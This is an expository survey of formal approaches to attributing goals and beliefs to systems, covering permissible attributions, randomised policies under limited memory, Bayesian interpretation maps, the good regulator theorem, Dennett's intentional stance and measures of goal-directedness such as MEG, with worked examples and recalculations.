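The doom environment is also a permissible attribution for this driver, and updating never changes it. McGregor and colleagues therefore go too far in their first paper when they say that *no* attribution to this driver can update by value-laden filtering.

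There are also exceptions, including this one, which isn't from the papers. A robot stands on an endless line in the dark. An apple lies one step to its left or one step to its right, with equal probability, and the robot succeeds if it ever reaches the apple. At each step, the robot moves right with probability p and otherwise moves left. If p = ½, the robot is certain to reach both places eventually, by a standard result on random walks, so its probability of success is 1. If p = 0.6, it is certain to reach the place on the right but reaches the one on the left with probability only 0.4/0.6 = ⅔, so its overall probability of success is about 0.83. For every value of p other than ½, the probability of success is less than 1.

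Like the driver's problem, this environment specifies the fair coin toss among memoryless policies. But here no policy with memory scores higher than the coin toss, so the unconstrained theorem applies and the attribution updates consistently. An observer can attribute the same random behaviour to a driver who wants the second exit or to a robot looking for an apple, but only the attribution to the robot updates consistently.

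### More memory doesn't remove the problem

McGregor and colleagues worry that the driver might look like a special case because he has only one memory state and his best policy is random. They therefore construct an example for unifilar machines with any number n of memory states.

With n = 2, the example is a game with a display that shows 1 or 2 at random and three buttons labelled 1, 2 and 3. The machine must press 3 first, or it can never succeed. After that, the game works as follows:

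- If the last number shown was 1, success comes at this step with probability ½. If it was 2, the probability is ¼.
- Pressing the last number shown keeps the game going.
- Pressing 3 gives one final chance of success, with probability ½, at the next step.
- Pressing anything else leads to doom.

A machine with three memory states can score 1 by using one state for the opening press and the other two to copy the display. A machine with two states has to use one of its copying states for the opening press as well. McGregor and colleagues argue informally that the only optimal two-state policy, with a score of ⅔, is to copy 1 but press 3 whenever the display has shown 2.

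A recalculation, which isn't in the paper, gives a different result. Let m be the machine's chance of success after the opening press, before it knows which number comes next. If the machine gives up on 2, then

m = ½(½ + ½m) + ½(¼ + ¾ × ½), so m = ¾.

If it copies 2 and gives up on 1 instead, then

m = ½(½ + ½ × ½) + ½(¼ + ¾m), so m = ⅘.

The second policy is better. Pressing 3 keeps the current step's chance of success, because the success signal comes at the same moment as the press. It only affects what happens if that chance fails, which is less likely when the number is 1. For the same reason, giving up on 1 is better than giving up on any higher number. The published formula fits a slightly different game, in which the machine gets the current number's chance of success only if it copies that number.

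| Two-state policy | Game as defined | Game that fits the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up on 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Gives up on 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 |

The example still shows that filtering fails, whichever two-state policy is best at the start. After the opening press, only perfect copying scores 1. A two-state machine needs both states to copy perfectly, and neither state can ever press 3, so such a machine could not have made the opening press. A machine that copies perfectly except that it presses 3 with probability 0.01 in its starting state, the state for the number 1, has only a 1% chance of getting past the opening press, so it scores about 0.01 in the original game. After that press, however, its chance of success is about 0.997, and smaller probabilities of pressing 3 bring this chance closer to 1.

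As with the driver, the scores in the evolved class have no maximum, so nothing in that class is optimal for the updated attribution. (A best two-state policy does exist at the start. The game ends quickly under every policy, which makes the score a continuous function of a machine's output probabilities.)

### When randomness is useful

The driver's coin toss is one example of a more general pattern. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) starts from the usual Bayesian case against randomising, which extends the averaging argument from success probability to expected utility. Icard then gives two reasons to randomise anyway. An agent may have no time to think further when the best option it has found involves randomness. Even an agent that can work out the best policy without any computational effort may need randomness if its memory is finite.

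The second reason matters more here, because it concerns how well a policy can perform rather than how hard it is to find. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.9, each equally likely, and a machine with two memory states has to guess after every toss which probability is the true one. One deterministic machine guesses 0.99 until the first tails and 0.9 from then on. The chance that its guess is right is about 68% after 100 tosses and 57% after 200. After 500 it is hardly better than chance, because tails has almost certainly appeared by then in either case.

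Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover showed in the early 1970s that a random machine does better. It also switches its guess to 0.9 on tails, but after each later heads it returns to 0.99 with a probability of about 0.03. In the long run it is right about 77% of the time. A deterministic machine can also discard an old tails by guessing from the latest toss alone, but then it is right only 54.5% of the time. The random machine uses chance instead of a counter to delay its return to 0.99, which tends to happen only after a long run of heads.

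Icard also gives a more ordinary driving example. A driver meets 35 stop signs at empty junctions. Each time he skips one, he has a 10% chance of a fine of 20 units, and stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ units in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, which has an expected cost of about 27.1. If the driver can't count his stops, his expected cost is 28.1 if he always stops and 71 if he never does. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 reduces it to about 27.4, nearly as low as with perfect memory.

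A limit on computing time doesn't seem to create the same need for randomness. According to Icard, most complexity theorists now expect that any problem a randomised program can solve in a feasible time also has a feasible deterministic solution.

### Do limits pick out the natural attributions?

McGregor and colleagues' framework can't yet explain why some attributions seem more natural than others. They suspect that bounded rationality may help, but say they have only made a start on this.

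A policy that is optimal among all policies is also optimal within any smaller class that contains it. Restricting the class therefore can't by itself rule out any permissible attribution, and it may add new ones. The doom environment remains permissible for every policy, and a deterministic policy's testing environment still specifies that policy.

The added descriptions can be valuable, though. They include the obvious ones of the forgetful driver who wants the second exit and of the robot that waits a thousand steps before picking a ripe apple. Neither is permissible when the comparison includes every policy.

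Penalising memory use could rule out some explanations of an agent's behaviour. In the doom environment every program scores 0, so with the penalty only the programs that use the least memory are optimal. An observer could then no longer say that a robot with an elaborate map believes nothing it does matters, because building the map would waste memory. Testing environments would also become less effective, because late deviations barely lower the score there and a small saving in memory could outweigh the loss.

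Accounting for memory use would require more than a transducer, because a transducer specifies only behaviour, and many programs with different memory requirements can produce the same behaviour. The theorist could assign each behaviour the memory requirement of the smallest program that produces it, but would still have to decide how much success probability to give up to save a unit of memory. Even then, the doom environment would remain a permissible attribution for a thermostat stuck on "off", because its program needs about as little memory as possible.

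## Reading beliefs and goals from internal states

Everything so far has used only the system's inputs and outputs. An engineer who can also inspect its internal states has more evidence. A robot's memory might hold one pattern after it sees an apple roll left and another after it sees one roll right, and it is natural to read these patterns as beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, worked out when an observer can consistently read internal states this way.

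### Interpretation maps

Their starting point is a machine with internal states m, which receives sensor values s. Its update rule gives the probability of each next state m′, given the present state and the sensor value. To read beliefs into the machine, an observer chooses two things:

- A *model* κ(h′, s | h) describes an imagined world with hidden states h. It gives the probability that the world moves from h to h′ and sends the machine the value s.
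- An *interpretation map* ψ turns each machine state m into a probability distribution ψ(h | m) over the hidden states. This is the belief that the observer attributes to the machine in state m.

The choice is consistent if the attributed beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. When everything is finite, this means that whenever the machine can move from m to m′ on receiving s,

Σ_h ψ(h | m) κ(h′, s | h) = P(s | m) ψ(h′ | m′) for every h′.

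The left side is the probability, according to the old belief, that the machine receives s and the world ends up in h′. Dividing it by P(s | m), the probability of s alone, gives the probability of h′ given s, so the new state m′ must encode exactly this posterior. If P(s | m) is 0, both sides are 0 and the new state may encode anything.

The real environment doesn't appear in the equation. A machine can therefore have consistent beliefs that are false, and moving it to a new environment leaves all its interpretations intact.

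### A thermostat with two states

An example that isn't from the paper is a thermostat that remembers only its last reading. It is in state C after a cold reading and in state W after a warm one. In the observer's model, each reading correctly shows whether the room is cold or warm, and the room then stays the same with probability 0.8. The interpretation map therefore assigns a probability of 0.8 to the room being cold when the thermostat is in state C, and 0.2 when it is in state W.

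The check for state C starts with a cold reading, which has probability 0.8 under the attributed belief. The probability of a cold reading followed by a cold room is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The thermostat stays in C, so the right side is also 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A warm reading has probability 0.2, and the probability of a warm reading followed by a cold room is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The thermostat then moves to W, so the right side is also 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The other cases work the same way.

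But the observer chose the 0.8, and any other probability would have worked, so the internal state alone doesn't determine what the thermostat believes. With 0.5, both states carry the same belief. With 0.2, the thermostat in state C believes that the room is probably *warm* by now, because rooms tend to change under that model.

In an example from the paper, a device keeps separate counts of heads and tails, both starting at 1. An observer can interpret it as learning the unknown bias of a coin. After three heads and one tail, the counts are 4 and 2, so the device expects heads next with probability 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The observer can also interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. Each additional head beyond the number of tails triples the odds on the first coin. With two more heads than tails, the odds are 9 to 1, and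 the device expects heads with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. (The paper's printed formula for the second interpretation swaps the coins, and its probabilities add up to ½.) Virgo and colleagues conclude that a system's dynamics can't determine the correct interpretation, although a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history might.

### How noise removes beliefs

The consistency equation allows many models but greatly restricts which machines can be described as updating a belief. Suppose every state can follow every other state on every reading. From a given state m, at least one reading has positive probability under the attributed belief, and after that reading the machine could be in any state. Every state must then encode the same posterior, so the belief never changes.

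A thermostat whose memory enters the wrong state once in a million steps is a machine of this kind, and has only trivial interpretations. It makes no difference how rarely the error occurs, because the equation depends only on which transitions are possible. Approximate updating might tolerate such errors, but the paper leaves it to future work. For now, the test excludes most physical devices with any noise in their memory.

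### Adding actions and rewards

A machine that only updates beliefs has no goal. Biehl and Virgo (2022) added a goal in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. Their system is a stochastic Moore machine whose action ω(m) is a deterministic function of its present state. The observer's model becomes κ(h′, s | h, a), so actions can influence the hidden state, and the observer adds a reward r(h, a) and a discount factor. Together these define a POMDP with an optimal policy π* that selects an action for each belief.

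Under their Definition 5, the machine has a consistent interpretation as a solution to this POMDP if

- the beliefs ψ(m) satisfy the consistency equation, with the machine's own actions in the model, and
- in every state, the machine takes the action that is optimal for the belief in that state: ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The hidden states and rewards need not exist physically. The machine never receives the rewards as input, much as a policy never receives the telos channel.

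Actions make the consistency equation harder to satisfy. Suppose a cold room stays cold with probability 0.8 without heating but only 0.3 with it. After a cold reading, the belief that the room is still cold should depend on whether the heating was on. The two-state thermostat ends up in state C either way, so it can't encode both beliefs. The observer can avoid this by using a model in which the reading gives the room's state *after* the change. State C then means that the room is certainly cold, whatever the thermostat did before. If warmth is worth enough compared with the cost of heating, and heating a warm room has no benefit, the thermostat solves the resulting POMDP.

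Definition 5 thus excludes beliefs that a machine has no memory to store. Behaviour alone would let us credit a device that always takes the same action with a belief that changed after its first step. If the device has only one state, Definition 5 allows it only one belief, which must stay the same after every update.

The definition is also stricter than the behavioural criterion, under which every policy has at least one permissible attribution. If noise can take a machine from any state to any other on every reading, all its states must share one belief, so it must take the same action in all of them. The thermostat with the one-in-a-million fault heats in state C but not in state W, so it solves no POMDP. Biehl and Virgo don't draw this consequence, though they restrict their definition to exact updating and don't claim that it is realistic for living things.

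Their example comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik, who had worked out the optimal policy for a small POMDP with two hidden states, two actions and two sensor values. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. After each sensor value it calculates a new m from a fixed formula. Starting from 0.5, two readings of 2 in a row bring it to the point where it changes its action:

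| Present m | Action | Next m after reading 1 | Next m after reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 2 | 0.648 | 0.120 |
| 0.120 | 2 | 0.612 | 0.105 |
| 0.105 | 1 | 0.227 | 0.638 |

A reading of 2 lowers m after action 2 but raises it after action 1, because the action affects what each reading indicates about the hidden state. The formulas all agree with Bayes' rule, but the reward table contains an error. When hidden state 1 is certain, the machine takes action 2, which has a reward of 0 in the table, even though action 1 has a reward of 4. The policy makes sense if the numbers are costs, as in Sondik's original problem.

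The example proves that such machines exist, but it is an easy case because the machine's state is the probability itself. The definition also covers machines whose states only stand for beliefs, as C and W do.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Robots and simulated animals that do their tasks with no apparent model seem to contradict this. In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a version of the claim that covers these cases too.

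In this setup, the agent and its environment are deterministic and run in discrete steps. An observer selects a *good set* G of pairs (m, h), where m is a state of the agent and h a state of the environment. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R, called a *regulating set*, that the coupled system never leaves once it is inside. Regulation only has to work from some starting points.

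Beliefs are simpler here than in the earlier papers. The agent's belief in state m is a set ψ(m) of environment states that it considers possible, without probabilities. After an action and a sensor value, the new belief must include every environment state that is still possible. It may include others, which amounts to forgetting. The observer also attributes a goal to the agent, given by a set φ(m) of acceptable environment states for each m. The agent *has a model* if its beliefs update consistently with some model of the environment. If, in addition, ψ(m) always lies within φ(m) and at least one belief is non-empty, the agent is a good regulator from its own point of view, as the observer describes it.

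By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator of an environment exactly when it is a good regulator from its own point of view, with that environment as its model. The observer takes the agent's belief when it is in state m to be the set of all environment states that R pairs with m.

The thermostat shows how this works, with numbers that aren't from the paper. Heating raises the temperature by one degree per step, and without heating it falls by one degree. The thermostat switches on after a reading of 21 °C or below and off after one of 22 °C or above, and the goal is to stay between 19 °C and 25 °C. It has several regulating sets, including these:

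| Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 21 | 22 |
| Intermediate | 19 to 21 | 22 to 25 |
| Largest | 19 to 24 | 20 to 25 |

With the intermediate set, if the thermostat is on and then gets a warm reading, the temperature must be exactly 22 °C, because it was at most 21 °C before. But the "off" state stands for anything from 22 to 25 °C, so it loses some of the information that could have been inferred. All three interpretations are valid.

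The proof is short because the beliefs are slices of R and the goal consists of slices of G. The system always staying within R is the same condition as its beliefs updating consistently, and R lying within G is the same condition as believing that the goal is met. The theorem therefore translates one description into another and provides no independent evidence that anything inside the agent represents the room.

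Virgo and colleagues accept this for their extreme case, a doorstop. It has only one state, so its single belief is the whole of R and never changes. They call this model trivial, however complicated R is, because it doesn't depend on the doorstop's state. A detective's beliefs change as the evidence rules out suspects, and many simple robots fall somewhere in between. The difference between the doorstop and the detective matters more than whether a model exists, but Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a way to measure it.

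### Being a model and having one

Conant and Ashby used "model" in another sense. Virgo and colleagues explain that a regulator is a model in this sense if it behaves like a coarse-grained copy of the system it regulates. Conant and Ashby also claimed more than they proved, since their proof covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex".

Control theorists developed a related idea, the *internal model principle*. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a dynamics-preserving map from the states of one system onto those of a simpler one. A twelve-hour clock dial is a model of the twenty-four-hour day in this sense. On the dial, 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. share a position, and advancing the time by an hour always moves the hand to the correct next position.

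The principle needs stronger assumptions than the good regulator theorem. The disturbances must come from an environment that nothing else affects, the controller must fully observe the thing it controls, and regulation must eventually succeed from every starting state. Baltieri and colleagues find a further assumption difficult to motivate. They show that a controller that models its environment in this sense also has a Bayesian filtering interpretation, again with possibilities in place of probabilities. This filtering is limited because the observations never affect the belief, just as the clock hand tracks the time of day without any input from the sun. A controller that is a model of its environment therefore also has a model of it, but a thermostat that depends on temperature readings from the room can have a model without being a copy of anything.

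### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats internal states as encoding beliefs about the outside world, but it derives those beliefs from how the system and its actual environment behave together. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor reconstruct the procedure from papers on the principle. Like computational mechanics, the procedure requires stationarity, but of the system and its environment together. For each sensory state, it pairs the average internal state with the average external state. An internal state then encodes a bell curve centred on the external state it is paired with. If a thermostat's metal strip bends by 2 mm on average at some sensor reading, and the room averages 19 °C at that reading, a 2 mm bend encodes a belief centred on 19 °C.

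This removes much of the observer's freedom. The probability that a cold room stays cold was arbitrary for the two-state thermostat, but anyone can measure it in an actual room. The principle also concerns approximate inference, so it doesn't require exact updating, a condition that excludes noisy machines.

The drawback, as Biehl and Virgo point out, is that the attributed model can't differ from the environment. This rules out false beliefs, which are often the ones that matter most. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which calls for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure in AI systems, gives the example of a pizza drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Explaining this behaviour requires a model that differs from the environment, which an interpretation map allows.

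The stationarity assumption is another limitation, since a robot that learns or wears out doesn't have fixed statistics. But the two approaches may be compatible. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor suggest that one could still allow every interpretation but count as best the one whose model is closest to the true environment. They don't know whether this principle can be written as a consistency equation.

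### Same behaviour, different insides

Internal criteria can separate devices that behave identically. The heating switch with the contact that gets dirty, for example, has the same transducer as the computer that stores the probability of a clean contact. Let the observer count each device's latest output as something that it senses. The computer's number then changes exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so it has a non-trivial interpretation as a belief about a contact. The real contact can change or stay the same after any output, so all its interpretations are trivial. (Neither paper compares these devices.)

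Interpretation maps also miss other internal differences. In *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, McGregor (2025) imagines that Alice hears a number N and has to say what 317 × N is. She hears "245" and, a little later, works out 77,665. "N is 245" and "317 × N is 77,665" are true in exactly the same possible circumstances, so philosophers say they have the same *intension*. But Alice can believe the first without yet believing the second. "Alice believes that …" is therefore *hyperintensional*, which means that replacing the statement after "that" with another of the same intension can make the whole sentence false.

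Her internal state carries the same information about N before and after the calculation, but only the later state holds it in a form ready to produce the answer. McGregor finds the same pattern in a bacterium that detects a chemical and, after a short delay, rotates its flagella one way for food and the other way for poison.

A test by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert can at least identify which information a system uses. Suppose Alice has also swallowed a capsule with N written inside. An outsider could learn N from the capsule or from her brain. Scrambling the number in the capsule wouldn't affect her answer, but scrambling what her brain retains of N would ruin it. The test therefore excludes the capsule, but it gives the same result for her brain before and after the calculation.

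Interpretation maps use probability distributions over states of the world, which have the same limitation. McGregor gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that Athens is less than 1,900 km from Berlin and 80% sure that Berlin is less than 500 km from Copenhagen. A consistent reasoner with these beliefs can give at most a 30% probability to Athens being 2,500 km or more from Copenhagen. (The paper says 15%, but the 10% and 20% doubts could add up to 30%.) A real person may give this a much higher probability until they put the two distances together. Assigning probabilities to sentences instead would allow for this, but would make it harder to derive actions from beliefs.

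McGregor compares one agent at two moments and doesn't offer a formal theory of form. The same point applies to two calculators that both answer ten steps after receiving N. One multiplies immediately and stores the product, while the other stores N and multiplies at the last step. They have the same transducer, and an interpretation map can assign both the same certainty about N at every step in between. An engineer could tell them apart by cutting the power to the multiplier at step five, but a power cut isn't one of the transducer's inputs.

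## When describing a system by its goals improves prediction

A goal can fit a system's behaviour perfectly and still give an observer no new information. Every deterministic policy is the only optimal one in its testing environment, which amounts to giving it the empty goal "act exactly as I do". Dennett's stricter criterion is that a system has beliefs and goals if describing it in those terms predicts its behaviour reliably and well. Several researchers have turned this idea into formulas, and each formula needs some way to exclude the empty goal.

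### Dennett's criterion

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett gives rules for choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. As jbkjr explains, the observer should attribute the beliefs the system *ought* to have, which are roughly the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For example, a customer in a pub showing a football match will probably know the score if they care about football. The observer attributes desires for whatever the system believes is good for it, and for the means of getting those things. The observer starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and revises this downwards if it falls short.

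McGregor and colleagues do not impose Dennett's rules, so their framework permits the belief that a single wrong move means certain failure. Dennett's rules exclude this belief for an ordinary robot because nothing in the robot's experience supports it. The goal "act exactly as I do" is also useless for prediction, because an observer would already need to know what the system will do.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples from Dennett's later chapter "Intentional Systems Theory". Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the path's shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact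 that can sustain the intentional stance. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot.

### Whether the patterns are real

Dennett's criterion seems to make goals depend on the observer. Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's post, expects programmers to treat a laptop as a person much less often than non-programmers do, because programmers know how it works. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a more extreme case, in which extraterrestrials can calculate everything humans do from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to humans to predict what humans do, so by Dennett's criterion humans might not have any, at least relative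 to the extraterrestrials.

Dennett replied that such beings would miss something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders some shares. He could have placed the same order by different movements, with the same effect on the market. If they don't see what those alternatives have in common, they have missed a pattern, however accurate their predictions. Dennett therefore considers belief an objective phenomenon, although an observer can detect it only by using the intentional stance.

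Dennett (1991) developed this reply in *Real Patterns*. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, notes that Dennett's account of what makes a pattern real depends on data compression. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. For example, a picture of black and white bars might have 900 dots, a tenth of them flipped by random noise. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. Describing the bars takes a few dozen bits, and recording which dots are wrong takes about 420 more, so using the pattern saves nearly half the bits. If noise has flipped half the dots, describing the bars saves nothing. The saving doesn't depend on anybody noticing the pattern.

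This makes the existence of a pattern objective, but the pattern need not be unique. One observer may prefer a very simple description that leaves many errors, while another prefers a longer one that leaves few. Dennett accepts that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could predict a person equally well, and that no deeper fact would then settle which set was correct. McGregor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about permissible attributions.

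Millhouse (2021) thinks it remains unclear how much realism Dennett's account supports, and proposes a test based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern, rather than on how well the pattern predicts. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret it that way. Gładziejewski focuses more on the observer, and argues that people learn about their surroundings by extracting real patterns from sensory data. If they do, that would help explain why we find the intentional stance so natural, but it wouldn't show that a particular thermostat has a goal.

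### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues replace the informal choice of stance with Bayes' rule. They consider two kinds of description. A *device* description specifies directly which outputs follow which inputs, while an *agent* description specifies a goal, and the outputs follow from pursuing it. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of ½ and then calculates

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

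Here M_agent is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the agents the observer considers. M_device is the same average over devices.

The experiments use a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes a best step towards it, except for random errors. The observer doesn't know the error rate, so it averages over all possible values, and it does much the same for devices.

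The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
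| Changes to another balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the system that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The system that changes balloons counts as an agent only if the observer allows for agents that occasionally switch goals. Otherwise, its agent score is 92.1, and the device description scores better.

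Comparing only two kinds of description can favour one of them even when both predict poorly. In the random case, the posterior probability of a device is 92%, but assigning each of the four moves a probability of ¼ would score 138.6, which is better than either the device or the agent description. The 92% therefore means only that the agent description is worse than the device description.

The result also depends heavily on the priors. Suppose, in an example that isn't from the paper, that a system walks ten steps in a straight line towards the red balloon, always with an empty cell ahead, and no step is a best move towards any other balloon. The agent description gives this behaviour a probability of about ¼ × 1/11 = 1/44, because there are four possible goals and an unknown error rate. The device description gives it 6/(11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286. The system is therefore an agent with probability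 0.87, even though "keep going" is about as simple a rule as a device can follow. The device description gives a lower probability because the observer has to learn separate probabilities for a device's four moves, but only one error rate for an agent.

The four goals in these experiments don't include the empty goal, "act exactly as I do". Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, which allows every goal and device that a computer program can specify and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). This version does allow the empty goal, so any device can be redescribed, with a few extra bits, as an agent whose goal is to behave like that device. Conversely, any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a program that works out the best actions for any given goal. If that program takes c bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about 2ᶜ to 1, however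 much evidence there is.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for slow calculation, so that a device can't contain a whole planner without a penalty. But agent descriptions still aren't penalised for the time their planning takes, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). This penalises the empty goal, since a goal that copies a 100-bit device now gets a weight of about 2^(−200) instead of 2^(−100), but they give no reason for doubling the exponent rather than, say, tripling it.

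### How complicated an equally good policy must be

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, considers how complicated any policy must be to do as well as the one under study. Her definition uses a prior ζ, which represents the beliefs an observer attributes to the policy, and a utility function U, which represents its goal. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some ζ and U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

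C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

C measures complexity in bits. ζ₀ is a reference prior that favours simple worlds, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rules of go and the aim of winning take 1,000 bits to describe, the prior takes another 200 bits, and any program that wins as often as the one under study has a complexity of at least a million bits. The program under study then has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 998,800 bits. A short description of its goal replaces a very long description of its behaviour, much as in Orseau and colleagues' example of AlphaGo.

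The definition excludes the goal "act exactly as I do" because its utility function would have to contain the policy itself, making C(U) about as large as C(π). Since the policies that do as well as π include π itself, g couldn't then be much above zero.

Kosoy's C includes a program's running time and memory as well as its length, plus the time and memory needed to construct the program. Length alone would give a low C to a very short program that plays perfect go by searching every possible continuation, even though it would take far too long to run. She takes logarithms of the times, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. She later noticed that a version using only program length also makes sense, because its reference prior is itself uncomputable. But a perfectly goal-directed policy in that version must be uncomputable too.

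Kosoy's formula, as stated, doesn't seem to prevent anyone from hiding the policy in the prior, although she says it does. Let ζ be a mixture that gives weight ¼ to ζ₀ and weight ¾ to a world designed around one particular policy. Then D is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however complicated that world is.

A device can play back a recording of 600 coin tosses as its actions in a world designed around it, where a light stays on until the first departure from the recording, then goes out forever. The goal is to keep the light on, with a discount factor of 0.999 and a maximum score of 1. The device scores at least 0.75. A policy that is certain to depart from the recording scores at most 0.59, so a policy that does as well as the device must reproduce the entire recording at least a third of the time. This takes a program of nearly 600 bits. The device therefore has a goal-directed intelligence of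 nearly 600 bits, minus the few bits needed to describe the goal, although it only replays coin tosses. Subtracting the description length of the prior, as the formula already does for the utility function, would prevent this result.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to exclude the empty goal. One is to penalise complicated utility functions, roughly as Orseau and colleagues and Kosoy do. The other, which MacDermott and colleagues choose, is to require the goal to concern something other than the system's own actions.

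They use a causal model, in which arrows show what affects what. The observer marks some variables as decisions and proposes a utility function over others. To predict how a system with this goal would behave, the observer considers every level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best. For each level, the prediction is the most random policy that achieves it. The idea is to assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. The system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, comes from the best of these predictions:

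MEG(π) = max E[Σ (ln π*(d) − ln(1/k))].

The sum is over decisions, k is the number of options at each one, and π*(d) is the probability of the system's actual choice d under the predicting policy π*, given what the system observes. The maximum is over predicting policies, and the average E is over the system's behaviour. MEG therefore measures improvement over a blind guess, which the device-or-agent comparison did not.

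MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and runs towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. With a single decision, the most random policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how well the mouse does. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the correct side a probability of 0.8. Then

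MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they note that its score could be made negative instead.

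The score doesn't change if the observer doubles all the utilities or adds a constant to them. It is zero for any goal that the system can't affect, so describing a system as certain that nothing it does matters scores zero. A policy gets the maximum score if it is the only optimal one. MEG thus resembles a graded version of McGregor and colleagues' notion of specifying a policy, except that the observer can't freely invent the environment.

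The result now depends on the choice of variables, as it earlier depended on the choice of prior. Consider a mouse that always runs left, wherever the cheese is. With the cheese as the target, it scores 0 because it gets the cheese half the time. With its own movement as the target, it scores 0.69 because a goal of going left predicts everything it does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the observer allows enough utility functions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. A low score isn't conclusive either, because the system may be pursuing something the observer didn't think to measure.

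One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. The agent followed the best policy except for a proportion of random moves. As this proportion rose from 0.1 to 0.9, MEG for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0. When the program instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, MEG fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

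In the other experiment, the agent always behaved optimally, but the goal region varied from one to four squares:

| Goal region | MEG, actual reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger target is easier to hit by accident, so hitting it is weaker evidence of a goal. The second column mostly follows this pattern, though it rises slightly at the end. The third column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicts that behaviour better. In the first row, the program should have found a utility function at least as good as the actual reward, but its search can get stuck and guarantees only a lower bound.

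The optimal policies score at least 16.8 for the actual reward, so making one move in ten at random seems to remove most of the score. This is probably because the predicting policies make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, whereas the agent's random moves don't depend on how much reward they lose. If so, a system's MEG can fall because of the kind of mistakes it makes as well as the number.

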